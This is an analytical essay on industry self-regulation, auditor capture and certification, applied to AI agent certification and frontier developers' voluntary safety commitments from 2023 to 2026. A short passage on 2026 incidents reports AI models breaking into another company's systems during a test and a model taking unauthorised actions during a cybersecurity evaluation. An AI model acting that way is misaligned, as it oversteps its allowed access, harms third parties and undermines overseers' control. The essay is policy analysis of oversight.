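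Much of the evidence comes from Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The association required every member to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes covered procedures and left each company to set its own pollution targets. Members assessed their own progress, and one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association hadn't expelled anyone for falling short.

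King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that facilities must report to the US government, weighting chemicals by toxicity. They estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

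Large firms, well-known firms, and firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is that members didn't improve faster, not that membership made them worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier.

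The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme would probably have looked like a success to anyone who tracked only its members. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members' rate of improvement didn't increase. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside pressure at companies that hadn't joined. They found no sign that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were joining in large numbers, so adverse selection affected who belonged at the start but didn't cause the scheme to unravel.

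Later studies of the programme's early years found different effects on pollution and accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tries to correct for firms' decisions to join. It finds that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, by the same researchers (2013), finds that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants.

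Both findings could be right. An explosion destroys a company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly affect its neighbours, so members may have followed the parts of the programme that paid for themselves and neglected the rest.

### What outside certification added

The association required outside certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

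King was more optimistic. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the industry had responded to his criticism by adding outside checks and a system for disciplining members, and that these changes seemed to have helped. But the study he cited on members' environmental management appeared in 2005, the year compulsory certification began, so it couldn't have measured certification's effects.

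The certificate's requirements may explain the disappointing results. A company had to show that it had a system for managing safety and pollution, but it didn't have to meet any particular target for either. An auditor could apply that test honestly and still certify a heavy polluter. By then, government rules had also come to require much of what the programme did, so certification may have added little.

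### Why nuclear operators were stricter with each other

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends teams to inspect and rate its members' plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

The operators had unusually strong reasons to be strict. A serious accident at one plant could lead the government or the public to shut down the others. US law also makes the owners of all the other large reactors contribute if an accident's damage exceeds the reactor's own insurance. The operators' mutual insurance company has also taken INPO's ratings into account when setting premiums, so a bad inspection could raise a member's premiums even without an accident.

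INPO could also call on a regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator lost less business by being careful. Because all these conditions were present together, we can't tell from INPO's record how much the insurance alone contributed.

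AI vendors share some reputational risk, as chemical companies did, but they don't normally pay for each other's accidents. A mutual insurer that covered many of them would make their position more like that of the nuclear operators. It would need enough members to spread the risk and a way to refuse careless vendors.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor can lose business by being strict. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They add that AI assessors may own shares in the companies they assess or hope to work for them later.

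The White House accord calls for independent audits but leaves room for these conflicts. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord neither names the auditors nor sets technical standards for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define independence either, so a firm could help design a developer's controls and then approve them. Desai runs an audit firm that would benefit from stricter rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also by an auditor, warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones.

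A good reputation can keep a certifier honest if it is valuable enough. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, models a certifier that can take a bribe for a false certificate but risks its future income by doing so. He finds that honest certification requires high prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise charge. One large certifier also has more to lose than each of several small ones, so honest certification is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it at the lowest cost.

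The audit firms in the invented market show why price matters. A firm that does 150 audits a year makes a profit of $500,000. If it values each year's profit at 80% of the previous year's, its future profits are worth $2 million today. If a false certificate has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would put the firm out of business, the expected cost of issuing one is $200,000. In the earlier example, a certificate could raise what one buyer would pay by as much as $386,000, so an unsafe vendor could pay the firm a bribe that left both better off, perhaps through a generous consulting contract.

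If ten firms share 1,000 audits, each breaks even and has no future profit to lose. Plenty of auditors prevents queues, but can also give each auditor less reason to be honest. Higher fees would restore that reason, but would also raise operators' costs and the tipping point. A single certifier would have the most to lose, but Lizzeri's work on monopoly certifiers suggests it might choose to reveal very little.

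### Paying auditors for the failures they catch

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) found in *Both Eyes Open* that paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch does not solve the problem if companies behave well only when a competent auditor is watching.

In their model, the law requires AI companies to use private regulators, which act much like auditors. An auditor can spend 1 on good tools, which give it a 60% chance of detecting unsafe work, or spend nothing and detect none. The companies see the auditor's choice before deciding whether to work safely. The AI race is the same as the one described earlier, except that a company caught working unsafely has to slow down to half the safe speed.

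The government can pay auditors in two ways. A "bounty" pays an auditor only for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant" incentive pays unless the government finds that the auditor missed unsafe work. The table shows an auditor's profit when the payment is 1.2, as in the main runs.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
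| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, good tools are never worthwhile for auditors. A bounty above about 1.67 would make them worthwhile if companies were always unsafe. But companies would then start working safely whenever they faced a well-equipped auditor, so these auditors would have no unsafe companies to catch. Auditors would stop investing in good tools, and companies would go back to working unsafely.

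The vigilant incentive favours good tools in the last row, where they matter most. It doesn't favour them when companies are always safe, because an auditor without tools then keeps the full payment. This is one reason some auditors in the simulations become complacent and unsafe work returns. A much larger payment would keep more auditors investing in tools, but it would also slow companies down where the risk is low.

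The result depends on the government finding the failures that auditors miss. A voluntary scheme could try to find them through surprise re-tests and accident reports, and make auditors return their fees when they miss something serious. In the model, companies are also matched with auditors, so they can't look for a lenient one.

### Choosing the easiest certifier

Companies that can choose their certifier don't always pick the easiest one. Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* studies the sponsor of a technology that needs an endorsement to persuade users. The sponsor chooses among certifiers that favour it to different degrees, and can also offer users concessions, such as free licences. Sponsors of attractive technologies choose friendlier certifiers and concede less, while those with weaker technologies need a tougher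 certifier to convince anyone.

Chiao's *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* reports evidence from real standards bodies that fits this model. The bodies friendliest to sponsors demanded fewer concessions and tended to attract better standards.

Suppose, for example, that a bank buys a refund agent only if it is at least 92% sure that the agent is safe. It starts out 60% sure that an unknown vendor's agent is safe. Passing the strict test from the earlier example would raise this to 93%, but passing the lax test would raise it only to 74%, so the unknown vendor has to take the strict test. If the bank starts out 90% sure about a famous vendor's agent, that vendor needs to pass only the lax test, which would raise the bank's confidence to 94%.

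This works only if the bank knows which test each vendor passed. If it treats both certificates as equally good, every vendor has a reason to take the lax test, and unsafe vendors benefit most.

It also creates a problem for a sponsor that wants to start with the most influential companies. A famous developer can bring in many others, but it needs a strict certifier the least. If it chooses a lenient one and the rest of the market copies it, buyers may come to expect the lenient certificate from everybody. Rules against choosing a certifier aren't an easy solution, because Lerner and Tirole find that partial regulation reduces social welfare when the standard is attractive.

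### When an early standard is hard to replace

Lock-in occurs when people keep using something because others use it, even though a better alternative exists. In a 1989 model, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance can decide which of two technologies wins. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a permanent choice based on its taste and how many earlier adopters chose each technology.

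Suppose that half of vendors prefer a strict standard by 5 points, the other half prefer a lax one by 3, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a standard's value. Once the lax standard is six adopters ahead, even vendors that prefer the strict one will choose it. The strict standard needs a lead of only four to win over the vendors that prefer the lax one. The lax standard wins 40% of the time, although vendors on average prefer the strict one. A small subsidy could change the outcome if spent early but might have no effect later.

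Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in 1985 whether companies would leave an old standard for a better one. The companies would switch if they all knew that the others also preferred the new standard, but if they weren't sure, they might all wait, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. Keeping the old standard can then be less risky than switching, as staying out was in the adoption game.

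Liebowitz and Margolis argue that lasting lock-in to a clearly inferior product is rare, because the owner of a better one can profit by helping customers switch. This argument is weaker for safety standards. Customers who can't see the difference in safety won't pay for it, and many of the people who would benefit aren't customers.

### A trap in the Two Genie Game

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a related trap. Villagers choose between two genies, which stand for AI agents. One tries to make each user feel satisfied, even if it hasn't really granted the wish. The other scores each wish by the harm it would do, and may modify or refuse the wish. Villagers hear about each other's experiences and tend to copy those who seem better off.

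Under certain conditions, the village has a tipping point above which the careful agent almost certainly takes over. The village must also be large enough, with more than ten people who have independent experiences if the tipping point is 40%, but small enough to tip before it runs out of resources.

The careful agent can spread while harming the village if it measures the wrong harms. Suppose the villagers say they value honesty most. The agent then refuses dishonest wishes but grants greedy ones, which please the person asking and slowly harm everyone else. By its own measure, it is doing well. Once everyone uses it, nobody can compare it with anything else, so the village never corrects the mistake. This happens only if the agent is much more useful to each user than its rival. If it is less useful, a badly chosen measure stops it from spreading.

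The model is very simplified. Its "audit" is just the agent's own scoring of harm, and resources in the model never recover. The trap is also permanent largely because villagers are assumed to learn only by copying each other. A real market has regulators, journalists and new companies that can introduce an alternative. Still, the model gives a sponsor a reason to preserve some basis for comparison, for instance by tracking accidents among uncertified vendors as well as certified ones.

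### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of auditors | Keeps out unqualified firms and those with conflicts of interest | Slower entry, fewer auditors and higher fees |
| Random assignment of auditors | Stops operators from choosing a lenient auditor | Auditors may lack the right expertise and have to learn each system from scratch |
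| Pooled fees | Frees auditors from depending on one client | Companies may avoid contributing, or gain influence over the fund |
| Tiered certificates | Lets strong companies stand apart from weak ones | More labels for buyers to understand, and more reason to bribe for a high grade |
| Expiry dates | Removes old evidence and lets new requirements take effect at renewal | More work for scarce auditors |
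| Public withdrawal | Gives members something to lose | Lost fees, possible lawsuits and doubts about the remaining certificates |

In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested several of these remedies together on the pollution audits that the law required of industrial plants. Under the normal system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and re-tested some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment can't show how well random assignment would work alone. A pollution reading is also much easier to re-test than the safety of an AI agent.

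Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund for AI in which an independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that leading companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each. Assessors would need accreditation, and the fund would periodically rotate those working with any one company. But a few large contributors could still put pressure on a voluntary fund by threatening to leave.

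Pollrich and Wagner find that a certifier is harder to corrupt when its certificates are less precise, because this limits the bribes a seller can offer. Full disclosure is most profitable for a certifier that cares a great deal about its future income, but one that cares somewhat less may be able to stay honest only with vaguer certificates. A new AI certifier with little money might therefore do better to start with a simple pass or fail, although buyers would learn less.

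Strict rules for auditors can also shut out small vendors. Desai argues that expectations should match the risks, since an assurance process that small developers can't afford would leave gaps in the market. A vendor whose agent drafts newsletters could have a cheaper audit than one whose agent moves money, as long as the certificate clearly showed the difference.

### Tightening a standard later

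Supporters of a weak standard often reply that it can attract companies first and become stricter later. Whether this works depends partly on how much the change costs. Suppose every operator in the invented market has joined the weaker scheme, in which compliance costs $10,000 to $50,000 and integrators assume a q of 0.8. If stricter tests add $35,000 per operator, an eighth of operators leave and the rest stay. If they add $45,000, more than a third leave at first, integrators then stop asking for the certificate, and the scheme collapses.

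Spreading the $45,000 over several years wouldn't prevent the collapse unless compliance became cheaper in the meantime. If integrators could see the improvement and raised their estimate of q to 0.95, every operator would have a reason to stay. But if buyers already overrate a scheme, raising its quality to the level they assume is unlikely to earn it anything extra.

Members may also block attempts to make a scheme stricter. Weak performers that joined when it was easy may have a say in its requirements, and they would vote to keep them easy to meet.

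Responsible Care became stricter without collapsing. The trade association had made the programme a condition of membership, so a company that left to avoid outside audits would have lost its other membership benefits too. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. But the studies of emissions and accidents suggest that a scheme can tighten its procedures and keep its members without achieving much more.

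The US government tightened its checks for the Energy Star label after a public embarrassment in 2010, when GAO investigators obtained the label for 15 fake products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. From 2011, it required tests in recognised laboratories and independent certification. Manufacturers already valued the label, and the agency that ran it didn't depend on their fees.

Web encryption is perhaps the best precedent, because browser makers tightened the rules after most sites had adopted it. In 2018, Chrome stopped trusting certificates from Symantec, which had been one of the largest issuers, after Google found serious failures in how it issued them. Google didn't rely on Symantec's fees, and websites could get a replacement from another issuer without giving up encryption. A large buyer of AI agents could likewise stop accepting certificates from a lax certifier, if vendors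 had a stricter one to turn to.

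## Safety commitments by frontier AI developers from 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made a series of voluntary safety promises since 2023. Like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, they have adopted procedures fairly readily. They have been much slower to make sacrifices that could set them back against their rivals, and in 2026 Anthropic, which had promised the most, withdrew its promise.

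### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. These included having outsiders test their models before release, developing ways to mark AI-generated content, and protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple brought the total to 16 in 2024.

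In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept these commitments, using only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may have kept its security measures private. The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' practices, since some companies were already using outside testers before they signed. Signing required very little and no company was penalized for falling short, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that these companies would make significant sacrifices.

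### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In the policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

OpenAI followed with a safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page lists six signatories that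 hadn't published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. So 12 of the 20 signatories had kept the promise ten months after the deadline.

All 12 frameworks describe safeguards for releasing a model. Nine give conditions for calling off a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. The halting conditions impose no burden on a developer until a model reaches the danger threshold, and the developer usually decides whether it has.

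*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median. If developers were copying the best of each other's work, most would score near 54%. They seem to have copied the idea of having a framework much more than its demanding parts.

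In the adoption game, publishing a safety framework probably benefits many developers whatever their rivals do, because it reassures staff, customers and legislators, and the company writes the text itself. Frameworks can therefore spread without a tipping point, and their spread is poor evidence that developers will take more demanding steps.

### Signatures and refusals in Europe

The EU's AI Act has placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A code of practice, published a month earlier, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached.

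OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The big Chinese developers weren't on the first list of signatories.

Meta's refusal didn't lead the others to withdraw. Based on the adoption game, the likely reason is that a signatory's main gain, an easier relationship with the regulator, doesn't depend on how many rivals sign. A company that refuses still has to obey the Act and show its compliance some other way, so the others still had reason to stay without Meta.

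### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic released a third version of its policy, which dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had never been absolute. The first version allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, and the second extended the exception to cases where a rival had reached the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

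Anthropic (2026) blamed the change partly on its tests, which could no longer show whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Meanwhile, the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

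In the new policy, Anthropic adds the argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. In the basic adoption game, a lone adopter harms only itself. If Anthropic is right, pausing alone would also harm everyone else, making it wrong as well as unprofitable. The argument assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the field safer, which critics dispute.

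Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* called Anthropic's justification spurious, arguing that a company that can't control its rivals can still lead by example. It also noted that Trump officials were then reportedly threatening Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract. That dispute was about using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the timing is weak evidence about the pause. Williams and Freund add that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

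Some observers were negative about Anthropic's change to its safety policy at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause development, and they thought the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, although the company mostly grades its own progress. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards.

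For other developers, the most important change may be in the safeguards Anthropic starts with. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which its old policy let it lower if rivals didn't match them. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt some of the stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Suppose two developers would each keep the stronger safeguards as long as the other did. If both follow the old rule, they start with strong safeguards and neither has a reason to change. If both follow the new rule, they start with weak safeguards and each waits for the other to adopt stronger ones. The two rules lead to different equilibria even though they prescribe the same response once a rival has moved.

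In one clause, however, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective than its own and cost about the same. This could spread cheap safeguards from one company to another, but it doesn't cover expensive ones such as a long pause.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a company can raise its rivals' standards by competing with them, which he calls a race to the top. Many of Anthropic's hires chose it because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he finds that after a few do, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

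If he is right, recruits play the same role as integrators in a certification scheme, and one well-known adopter can start the process without a critical mass. But this pressure is limited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lacking a safety practice costs a rival $20 million a year in lost recruits. It would spend $2 million on a safety framework to win them back, but it wouldn't delay a model worth $1 billion. A company that paused might even lose recruits who want to work on the newest models. Once rivals have matched a practice, it also stops attracting recruits until some company goes further.

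The evidence for the race to the top is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he asked the recruits to pass the message on. The early frameworks fit his account, as do the filters that block questions about biological weapons. Anthropic says some other companies now use similar filters. These cost more than a written framework, so the race to the top may have spread at least one fairly demanding practice.

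Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Some critics doubt that Anthropic behaves differently enough from its rivals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that includes $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weaker scaling policy, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

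Amodei replied with his own list, including support for California's safety law, strict biological safeguards, a delayed release of the Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to China-based companies. He defended the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business and the policy changes as necessary flexibility, but agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

His list shows that Anthropic has been willing to lose money for safety. A race to the top also needs rivals to follow, and there is little sign that they did on the most expensive items. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI was withdrawing its support for export controls while Anthropic continued to back them. Imitation can also weaken safety commitments. Williams and Freund worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own.

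### Incidents and pauses in 2026

Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic still argued that a pause by one developer would only change who led the field. A credible slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. The request for checks suggests a fear of free riding as well as a coordination problem.

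Two leading developers nevertheless paused some training that summer. OpenAI did so for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused training unreleased models for several weeks after one of its models took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

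These pauses are consistent with the adoption game. A company whose model has just attacked somebody else's computers gains from stopping to fix the problem, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic also had similar accidents in the same summer, so each lost less ground by stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

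In November, Anthropic also postponed training its next frontier model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. If the leading American developers are three months apart, six weeks is about half that gap.

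Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the documents for its share offering in October, and it released two new models three weeks before the announcement. A false statement in those documents would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But rivals can't make their own restraint depend on a delay they can't observe, so it is poorly suited to starting a cascade.

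### The accord of September 2026

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the White House accord of 29 September calls for four layers of control. A developer should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from entering other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

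Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the agreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, the head of the chip maker AMD and two executives of the data company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times. All six signatories had already published safety frameworks, but so had Microsoft and Amazon. Meta had refused the European code but accepted this agreement, which created no new legal duties.

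CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that President Trump called the accord morally binding and praised the companies for policing themselves. The companies also had reason to fear something stricter. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had reported that the leading developers were working with the White House on an earlier effort partly to avoid harsher measures. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that in October a vice chair of the task force overseeing relations with the companies suggested that the government could check their safety claims itself.

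The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the task force on 3 December, when they agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a softer commitment, that companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

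A shared public deadline is a sensible answer to a coordination problem, because no company has to go first. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no technical standards for the auditors and no deadline for them to finish. A signatory could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a lenient firm.

### Who would do the evaluating

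Few organisations can examine a frontier developer closely. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and much the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, excluding customer data and the design of its models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, and METR, in the highest tier, has similar publishing rights. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge.

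SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer, because reading its internal documents alone would take most of their time. If all six signatories of the accord wanted the same arrangement, they would need 36 evaluators. Companies of this size can afford that many, but each evaluator needs rare technical skills and no stake in the company under review.

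METR is funded by donations, including about $17 million in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations. This protects it from the pressure that a paying client can put on an auditor, but its income doesn't rise when more developers want evaluations, so its growth depends on donors. The UK's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in government funding in 2025. But it has national priorities and can't simply become the auditor of six American companies.

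Evaluators need AI developers' employees to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found that they broke rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. All three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with the evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

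The public statements don't settle who is right. But if employees believe that a conversation with an evaluator could end their careers, they will say less, even if OpenAI had good reasons in this case. A few days later, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and disclose any limits on access. A developer with nothing to hide would lose little by accepting these rules, so a refusal would be some evidence that it has something to hide.

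### What state laws make compulsory

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require such audits.

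These laws remove the choice described by the adoption game for only some steps. A covered company can no longer save money by publishing nothing, so a careful developer needn't worry that its rivals will do so. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. That is probably enough to make companies publish a document, but it would hardly persuade one to delay a valuable model.

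A legal duty to follow their own frameworks can also lead companies to promise less. Since SB 53, a company that breaks an ambitious promise could face a penalty as well as some damage to its reputation. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, and Calvin complains that it is weaker than the scaling policy and doesn't bind the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic dropped its pause promise two months after the law took effect. It didn't give SB 53 as a reason, but any developer's lawyers would now examine such a promise more closely.

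The Illinois audits could ease the shortage of evaluators, because audit firms can expect yearly demand from the largest developers starting in 2028. But the Pentagon's experience with cybersecurity assessments shows that a legal deadline doesn't create assessors by itself, and that a government can suspend the requirement when it becomes unpopular.

Congress could also replace the state laws. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that federal law adopt recent and pending state rules, according to Khan (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts the voluntary White House commitments among the building blocks for such a system. Developers that fear being undercut should want rules that bind their rivals too. But a company might also support a federal law because it is weaker than the state laws it replaces. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's draft bill wasn't clearly better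 than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### Imitation, law or incidents

The steps that developers have taken differ greatly in what they cost a company acting alone.

| Step | How far it has spread | Cost to a company that acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories by December 2025 | Staff time, and embarrassment if it breaks its word |
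| Promising to halt development if safeguards fall short | 8 of 12 frameworks in December 2025, after which Anthropic dropped its promise | Nothing until the clause applies, then possibly its place at the frontier |
| Hiring an outside auditor | Six companies, due by 31 December 2026 | Fees and access to confidential material |
| Letting evaluators work inside the company and publish | Anthropic, with METR | Unwelcome findings that it can't veto |
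| Delaying a model by weeks | OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 | Part of a lead of a few months |

Imitation is a good explanation for the first few frameworks, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic within eight months and used a similar structure. But METR was urging the whole industry to adopt this kind of framework, so all three companies may have been responding partly to METR.

Copying a successful rival is a less convincing explanation for the other nine companies on METR's list. Every company on the list had signed the Seoul commitments, and most of the nine published their safety policies around the Paris deadline. If developers had simply been copying a rival, some that had not signed should have published too. Companies that already planned to publish were also more likely to sign, so the deadline may have had less effect than the timing suggests. Still, promising governments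 to publish by a set date seems to have had more effect than a rival's example alone.

State law came too late to explain that wave of commitments, although the prospect of it may have contributed. California's legislature passed a bill requiring safety protocols in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. So far, the main effect of state law has probably been to keep existing frameworks in place. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it could drop its promise to pause because no law required one, but state law still required it to publish a framework.

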